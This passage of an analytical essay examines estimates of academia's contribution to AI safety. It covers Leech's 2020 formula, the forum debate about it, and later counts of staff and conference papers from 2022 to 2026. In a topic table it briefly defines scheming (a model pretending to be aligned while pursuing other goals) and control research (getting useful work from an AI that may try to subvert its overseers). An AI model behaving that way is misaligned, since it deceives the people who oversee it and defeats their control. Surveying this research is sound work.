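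One commenter suggests that outsiders with academic freedom who happen to know the right things may, by luck, make progress on fundamental, mathematical or philosophical questions. Making an AGI safe, however, might be a large engineering project that only its builders understand, much as the Wright brothers wouldn't have had much to say about the safety of a modern jet. If so, academia would help most with the theoretical work that Leech's formula leaves out, and least with making an AGI safe.

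Replying to Shlegeris, Leech agreed that it would be good to break AGI control into classes of problem and see where indirect work is much less useful, but he said his model already had enough degrees of freedom to make him nervous. His worry is fair, since a separate discount for each class would require several more guesses without adding any data.

### Safety compared with capabilities

Another commenter said the post had annoyed them, which they meant as praise, and that they had moved a bit towards Leech's position. They still objected that he credited research for its safety benefits without considering its other effects. They wanted to look at differential progress, meaning whether a piece of work advances safety more than capabilities. To them, almost all EA safety work seemed to favour safety, while most mainstream work seemed neutral or seemed to favour capabilities. They asked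 for counterexamples on both sides.

This objection applies to about 70% of the relevant academic work in the worked example, which is a by-product of capabilities research. Giving no credit for by-products would cut academia's contribution from 122 to 36, about a third of EA's. Subtracting the harm done by faster capabilities progress could make it negative, but the thread contains no figures for that harm.

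Leech cited Garfinkel's example of a house-cleaning robot that nobody will buy until it has roughly the right goals. According to Leech, Garfinkel saw this as good news because it gives companies a massive economic incentive to do some alignment work and holds capabilities back until they have done it. On this view, safety and capabilities can advance together without capabilities getting ahead.

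Leech saw that the robot example could also count against him. Methods that are good enough for weak systems may fail on strong ones, and mid-term safety work could contribute to a feedback loop that advances capabilities more than safety. *When is AI safety research harmful*, another post on the EA Forum, argues that early robots would not be profitable if they killed babies while cleaning houses, so safety research that fixes such faults makes weak systems worth selling. If AI skills then arrive in sudden jumps, later systems may look safe until they become dangerous. The example therefore helps Leech only if the methods that make the robot saleable would still work on much more capable systems.

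### Parts that can't replace each other

These objections are about how much to add to the total, but another commenter questioned whether a total is the right thing to look at, because some parts of AI safety are substitutes and others are complements. Amplification, in which people use AI assistants to help them supervise more capable systems, does a similar job to debate, so it's fine if people neglect one of them. The commenter gave alignment and robustness as an example of complements, since we probably need to solve both.

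Academia could contribute a lot to AI safety and still leave something essential severely neglected. Suppose that safety needs equal progress on two parts, and that 200 people work on one and 10 on the other. The outcome may be little better than it would be with 10 on each. Academics tend to work on what they can publish and fund, so they are unlikely to spread themselves evenly over the parts that AGI alignment needs. Their contribution can even raise the value of working on the neglected part, because progress there is more useful when the other part is in good shape.

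Inner and outer alignment came up in the thread as another pair of necessary parts. Outer alignment means training a system on an objective that captures what people want, and inner alignment means that the trained system actually pursues that objective. Leech said he hadn't meant to imply that direct work was unnecessary, and thought the ratio between complementary parts would be interesting to study. He added that a lot of progress in designing rewards could do harm if progress on inner alignment didn't match it. His estimate can't account for any of this, because it gives all relevant work the same weight and adds it up.

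### Industry and explainability

Dan Elton thought Leech had missed how much safety work companies do. Elton was working to get AI models into hospital radiology clinics. The models often failed on images unlike their training data, so his team had to build other models to spot anomalies and check that a scan showed the right body part in the right orientation. He argued that every major company trying to use machine learning has similar trouble and a strong commercial reason to fix it. He also pointed to legal pressure to make models explainable, and to public embarrassments such as Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that produced offensive messages.

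Elton concluded that a lot of the work on aligning systems built with known methods was not very neglected, including much of the work at the AI company Anthropic and the research group Redwood. He still wanted some people in EA to do it, and conceded that academics might have trouble getting the necessary computing power and data. He objected to how much of EA's money went to this work while agent foundations declined.

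Leech agreed that industry was more significant than academia, even though industry publishes much less. He asked Elton for information about companies' unpublished research. He questioned the example of Tay, which, as he understood it, had become racist only after thousands of hostile messages.

Elton was much more critical of explainability research. He believed that over 90% of it had very little value for understanding how AI models work inside, and therefore no relevance to existential safety. He said most of it explains a model's output after the fact to increase people's trust, often without measuring whether trust goes up or considering whether it should. He cited work by Adebayo and colleagues, which he took to show that the most popular methods are useless for understanding a model's mechanism. He also cited Hase and colleagues, who found that such methods don't help people much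 to predict what a model will do. He made an exception for the Circuits project, in which Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI studied individual neurons and the connections between them, but he called this work laborious and warned that its tools might not carry over to new kinds of network.

Elton seems to hold explainability to a stricter standard than robustness. A filter that catches an upside-down scan makes a radiology product safer, but it seems unlikely to help much with AGI. If most explainability research fails because it never reaches the mechanism, much commercial robustness work may fail for a similar reason, which would make the field more neglected than Elton says. His 90% is a personal estimate, and it doesn't necessarily undermine Leech's, because the worked example already assumes that only 10% of short-term safety work carries over, and then takes off a further 80%.

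In his reply, Leech agreed that confusing trust with trustworthiness was toxic, and said he tended to ignore research labelled explainable AI. But transparency was his clearest example of academic work that helps with alignment, and he had cited its popularity with academics. If he ignores much of that literature, its size is poor evidence of academia's contribution.

Someone also linked to Critch's later ranking, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, which scores interpretability highly. This needn't contradict Elton, because Critch was rating how much contributing to an area or learning from it might help, and an area can be a very good place to work even if most of its existing papers are useless. For the same reason, multiplying Critch's scores by the number of people in each area wouldn't give the value-weighted count that Leech wanted.

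### Formal methods

The commenter who raised differential progress also dismissed formal methods, such as formal verification. Another commenter asked why Stanford and Carnegie Mellon were then trying to combine them with AI safety, and why Paul Christiano had suggested they could help avoid catastrophes. The first commenter then narrowed the claim, saying that formal methods aren't useful yet and will need more pure safety research first.

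A proof needs a precise statement of what to prove, usually a formula in a logic that can express claims such as "this never happens". Researchers were adapting the proof techniques to neural networks, but nobody knows how to write such a formula for recognising kittens, let alone for "doesn't manipulate us". The commenter added that AI was also a way for specialists in formal methods to get money and prestige, and knew of a funded project in France that seemed really useless for AI.

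*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a later talk, describes a longer chain of difficulties. The chain runs from properties, the things that should always or never be true, to the specification of what a system does, then to the implementation, and finally to physical reality. There is a substantial gap at each step, so a perfect proof about a program can still leave people unsafe. The speaker's own testing library, Hypothesis, skips the specification and checks a program directly against properties that users write down, but users still have to know which properties they want.

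The objection doesn't apply to some narrow requirements that engineers can state exactly, for example that a tiny change to an image must not change its label. For the larger goals, formal methods seem to complement the work of finding specifications. They may be worth almost nothing for alignment today but a lot if others find those specifications, so a single discount can't represent their value.

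### The correction about MIRI

Leech also made a factual mistake. As evidence that serious alignment researchers believed in work on current systems, he wrote that about half of MIRI's research since 2016 had been on its machine-learning agenda, apparently to cover the chance of prosaic AGI. A commenter called Max had heard that MIRI never did much work on that agenda because the key researchers left. Rob Bensinger of MIRI confirmed this, adding that MIRI's researchers still looked at the agenda's problems periodically but mostly hadn't found them tractable enough to justify a heavy focus. Leech flagged the correction in the post and said he should have paid more attention to his confusion when he read MIRI's old announcement.

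Bensinger didn't think any of MIRI's major programmes had been about prosaic AGI. He separated the claim that people can align a prosaic AGI from two weaker ones: that AGI may come from descendants of current techniques, and that working with current systems can improve our understanding of alignment. He thought the machine-learning agenda was based on some combination of the weaker claims, and on the view that aligning an AGI would take deep new insights. Leech could therefore no longer cite MIRI as an example of an organisation betting on prosaic AGI. The objection doesn't refute his weak hypothesis, which only requires that some work on current systems will carry over. Someone can believe that and still expect AGI to need ideas nobody has had yet.

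## How the estimate was reused and what later counts show, 2022 to 2026

### The dispute over universities in 2022 and 2023

In *The role of academia in AI Safety* (2022), EA Forum member PabloAMC argued that it was time to make AI safety a respected academic field. PabloAMC granted that academia is bureaucratic and slow, but thought it forces people to give concrete answers to well-defined problems, which the field badly needed. Jaime Sevilla suggested a division of labour modelled on image recognition. The safety community would create a public competition like the ImageNet challenge, and academics would build the equivalent of AlexNet, the neural network that won that challenge by a wide margin in 2012.

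Steven Byrnes offered mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network computes internally, as a counterexample. It had been a well-defined problem for at least two years, he said, yet a disproportionate amount of the progress had come from Chris Olah and collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic. Sevilla thought this wasn't entirely fair, since academics had made most of the important advances in interpretability as a whole, such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each feature of an input contributed to a model's output. Elton had dismissed this kind of after-the-fact explanation in the comments on Leech's post, so Sevilla's reply will only persuade someone who thinks such explanations help with AGI. Byrnes's example has a weakness too, since Transformer later reported complaints from language-processing researchers that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability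 tended to rediscover existing methods.

Lukas Gloor added that academics who are good at original thinking in unsettled fields often end up at EA organisations, so those who stay in academia need someone else to supply well-posed problems. If he's right, the average academic's work should be discounted more than the talent in universities would suggest.

Byrnes also suspected that if a donor endowed a professorship in AGI safety, the university would spend the money on whatever its professors would have done anyway and put "AGI safety" in the press releases. Such relabeling would make later counts less reliable, since most of them rely on the descriptions in the papers.

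A year later, *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* (2023) predicted that academic safety research would grow faster than work by independent researchers and safety organisations and, less confidently, faster than work at companies. The reasoning was that most people newly interested in doing or funding safety research would turn to universities first. The evidence was thin, consisting of one faculty member at the University of Amsterdam who wanted to design a course and four others who were reading about the subject. Several commenters doubted that the new work would be relevant. One expected most of it to be near-term and flawed, but thought 0.05% might turn out to be critical for alignment because academia is so big. This is roughly Leech's argument, but with a much smaller share of the work assumed to be relevant. Another commenter linked to Leech's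 post.

### Hilton's three estimates

By then 80,000 Hours had already used Leech's method. In January 2023, Hilton estimated how many people were working directly on existential risks from AI, in full-time equivalents (FTE), which add up part-time contributions. He did this in three ways:

| Method | Technical safety, mean FTE | 90% interval | Governance and strategy, mean FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
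| Staff of organisations in AI Watch | 196 | 76 to 536 | 151 |
| Leech's method, adapted | 580 | 125 to 1,848 | 100 |
| McAleese's 2022 list of organisations, adapted | 267 | 110 to 552 | 81 |

The gap arises because two of the methods estimate how many staff at listed organisations do relevant work, which leaves out computer scientists in unlisted departments. Leech's method instead takes a share of all academic computer scientists. For governance, his figure falls between the other two, which suggests that academics in technical fields account for most of the gap.

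If academics missing from the lists account for the whole gap between 580 and 267, they amount to 313 FTE. That is about 0.35% of the working time of 90,000 computer scientists. A share that small would be very hard to confirm or rule out by looking at departments from outside.

The 580 measures something different from Leech's estimate, so it is not an update of his claim. Hilton counted only time spent on work that seemed related to existential risk, and changed Leech's relevance figures to fit. He deliberately left out indirect work, which was the main subject of Leech's post. He also added an estimate for academics outside computer science, whom Leech had excluded.

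Hilton combined the methods with a geometric mean, which gives about 312 FTE for technical work and 107 for governance. 80,000 Hours published the total as roughly 400, replacing an earlier estimate of 300. Without Leech's method, the technical figure would have been about 229. Hilton spent only about two days on the estimate because he thought that neither 300 nor 400 would change anyone's decision. McAleese later commented that a few thousand FTE seemed a minimally sufficient number, judging by similar problems in the past. Even the upper end of the interval from Leech's method is below that.

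### Counting staff in 2025

McAleese updated his own count in September 2025. He listed 70 technical safety organisations, with 620 full-time-equivalent staff at those still active, and 45 non-technical ones with 489. He rounded the staff totals to 600 and 500. Technical staff had grown by about 21% a year, and his 2022 model had predicted only 484 for 2025.

A technical safety researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that this was really the number of people working at AI safety organisations. Many academics work on safety without belonging to such an organisation or using the label. The list also seemed to omit several Chinese groups, and it gave the researcher's own centre 10 FTE when 18 would have been closer. The researcher accepted that some staff of safety organisations don't work on safety, but expected the undercount to be larger. McAleese agreed, and gave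 the example of a self-described language-model researcher who splits their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods but counts as zero in his estimate.

The active university groups on McAleese's list add up to roughly 130 FTE, about a fifth of the technical total. Leech had guessed that perhaps a third of EA safety work happened at universities. The lower share could mean that companies and non-profits have grown faster, but the comparison is weak because a list of organisations is a poor way to find academics.

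### Counting conference papers

Papers are easier to count than people, and counting them includes work by researchers who could not be found through any list of organisations. The fullest count, from 2026, covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). A language model used each paper's title and abstract to put it in one of four classes: frontier AI safety and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to the paper.

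| Conference year | Safety share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The project also searched the full text of the safety papers for names on a curated list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgment or a passing mention. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers were affiliated with or acknowledged a name on the list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with available text did, or 16%.

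Nine papers are too few to say much about 2019. But about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers from all years had a tracked connection, which implies about a third for 2019 to 2025 combined. The fall to a sixth in 2026 is therefore probably real. The search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%.

A second study, Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (2026), found nearly the same growth. It classified 69,290 papers from ten machine-learning, language-processing and ethics venues, and found that the number of safety papers rose from 34 (0.5%) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. In both studies the share rose sharply between 2023 and 2024. Silva and Oduro were mainly asking whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities, and found that none of the safety papers named these communities.

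Silva and Oduro tested their labels more thoroughly. A model from another developer agreed with 98% of the first-stage decisions to keep or drop a paper. When the two models disagreed on a label, one author judged the case, siding with the study's label in 96 of 131 cases. However, the two studies are not independent, because they cover three of the same conferences, both used DeepSeek models, and both adopted a narrow definition that puts general robustness and explainability in a separate class.

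That definition matters because Leech expected most of academia's accidental help to come from robustness and explainability. The conference counts can therefore test his forecast that academics would take up safety, but they are very weak evidence of how much de facto safety work there was in 2020.

Broader definitions give much larger counts. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory, counted about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, or only about 2% of AI research, using a definition meant to capture "everything in the ballpark". The worked example of Leech's formula happens to assume the same 2% for short-term safety, so at least one of his inputs now has a rough measurement. The share of short-term work that carries over to AGI has still not been measured.

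### Which topics the new papers cover

The growth is very uneven:

| Topic | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro's ten venues, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 422 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
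| Agent foundations | 27 | 37 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |
| Model organisms | 5 | 3 |
| All safety papers | 2,328 | 2,182 |

Red-teaming is attacking a model to find its failures. Scalable oversight is the supervision of systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. A scheming model pretends to be aligned while pursuing other goals. Model organisms are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the result. Control research is the search for ways to get useful work out of an AI that may be trying to subvert its overseers.

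The last few topics barely appear, though they are close to what EA safety researchers have worried about most. If progress on them is a necessary complement to progress on interpretability, another 600 interpretability papers won't make up for the gap. But conferences are a bad place to look for this work, because much of it comes out as preprints, company reports and forum posts. Leech's review of 2025 lists 22 outputs on control, more than twice as many as the three conferences accepted in eight years.

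It's hard to say how much the conference counts miss overall. *You should go to ML conferences* guesses that conferences hold two to three times as much safety-relevant work on existing methods as someone would find by following LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and similar channels. If that is about right, leaving out the forums would distort the balance between EA and everyone else but wouldn't reverse it for this kind of work. For work on scheming or control, the omission could easily reverse the balance.

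### Has the forecast come true?

In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech forecast that academia would eventually dwarf EA's contribution, and wrote that the trend mattered even more than the level at the time. He looks right so far on the number of papers. Between 2019 and 2026, annual safety papers with a tracked connection grew from 5 to 150, and those without one grew from 4 to about 800. Safety papers at the three conferences doubled between 2024 and 2025, while technical staff at safety organisations grow by about a fifth a year, according to McAleese's figures, so most of the new authors must have come from outside those organisations.

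The untracked papers need not have come from universities, since they can also come from any company that isn't on the list. The tracked group also includes many academics, because it covers university institutes such as Mila in Montreal, and professors whose only connection is a grant from Open Philanthropy, the largest EA-aligned funder of safety research. The split between tracked and untracked papers is therefore a poor guide to how much universities contribute compared with companies, but it is a fair proxy for Leech's own line between EA and non-EA safety, because he counted EA researchers at universities as EA.

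Two sources do count universities and companies separately. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted research on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They found 795 papers on safety and reliability from six American universities and 383 from five large AI companies. In ETO's *ai safety* tables for 2019 to 2024, eight of the ten most prolific organisations are universities or research institutes, led by Carnegie Mellon with 646 articles. The other two are Google and Microsoft. Both sources use broad definitions, which favours universities. IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* found only 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024.

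The companies do better on citations. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities. In the ETO data, Google's articles average about 200 citations and Carnegie Mellon's about 90. The companies' fame probably explains some of the difference, and Strauss and colleagues note that companies often refine ideas that academics had first. Still, weighting papers by citations makes the academic lead much smaller or eliminates it.

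Companies also do work they never publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer about a large review process in which policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications. Paper counts will understate the contribution of a company that works like this. The totals for universities and companies also cover several years, so they don't show which has been growing faster, and the 2023 prediction that academia would outpace companies remains untested.

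Another difficulty is that people can write a safety paper without making safety their career. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined twelve conferences and found 9,634 authors whose relevant papers were all about safety. Only 1,233 of them had written more than one. Some of the rest had only just started, but many probably wrote one safety paper while working mainly on other things. Their headcount is about fifteen times McAleese's 620, and most of the difference may be people who spent a few months on the subject.

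None of these counts measures value, and some of the growth could be the relabelling that Byrnes expected. Silva and Oduro guarded against this by dropping papers that mentioned safety only as a side note, which removed about a third of their candidates, but an abstract can still make safety sound more central to a paper than it was. The counts are also consistent with the sceptic's view that 0.05% of academic safety work might be critical. At that rate, about one of the 2,328 papers from the three conferences would be critical.

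### Leech's later reviews

Leech and colleagues have since published an annual review of technical AI safety, which had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Its *Methodology* page gives two reasons for the increase: "We looked harder and the field has grown." It puts the field's growth at around 20% a year, which would have raised 200 links to only about 290 by 2025, so most of the increase comes from looking harder. For 2025 the team collected more than 3,000 candidate links from searches for terms such as "AI alignment" and "steerability", the papers of about 120 safety researchers, and every post on the Alignment Forum.

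The 2025 review also defines its subject differently from the 2020 post. In 2020, Leech counted anything that helps with controlling an AGI, whatever its purpose. The review covers technical work "intended to prevent future cognitive systems from having large unintended negative effects", which leaves out most of the accidental help that the 2020 estimate was about. This is sensible for a guide to the field, since nobody could list every paper that might turn out to be useful, but it means the reviews can't be used to update his estimate. They also sort most work by research agenda rather than employer, and contain little about academia's share beyond a remark that the academic safety scene in China is growing.

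The largest group in the 2025 review works at companies. The review estimates that more than 500 FTE "in some sense" work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model by optimising its outputs. They are mostly in the teams that train models after their initial training on text. McAleese's list has 90 FTE for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta combined. Leech's 2020 question about whether academics count as safety researchers also applies to the other 400 or so people in the review's estimate. Their work makes products behave as customers and employers want, which may or may not help with much more capable systems.

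In his commentary on 2025, Leech calls iterative alignment the world's de facto strategy, a stack of techniques that everyone admits are individually weak. He complains that companies don't disclose the full stack, so outside researchers test methods one at a time, in conditions unlike those the models actually run in. If so, academics may be working on the right methods but learning less than they could about whether the combination is safe. Leech also says he would like to give a single number for the year's net change in safety, weighing alignment progress against the growth in dangerous capabilities, but can't.
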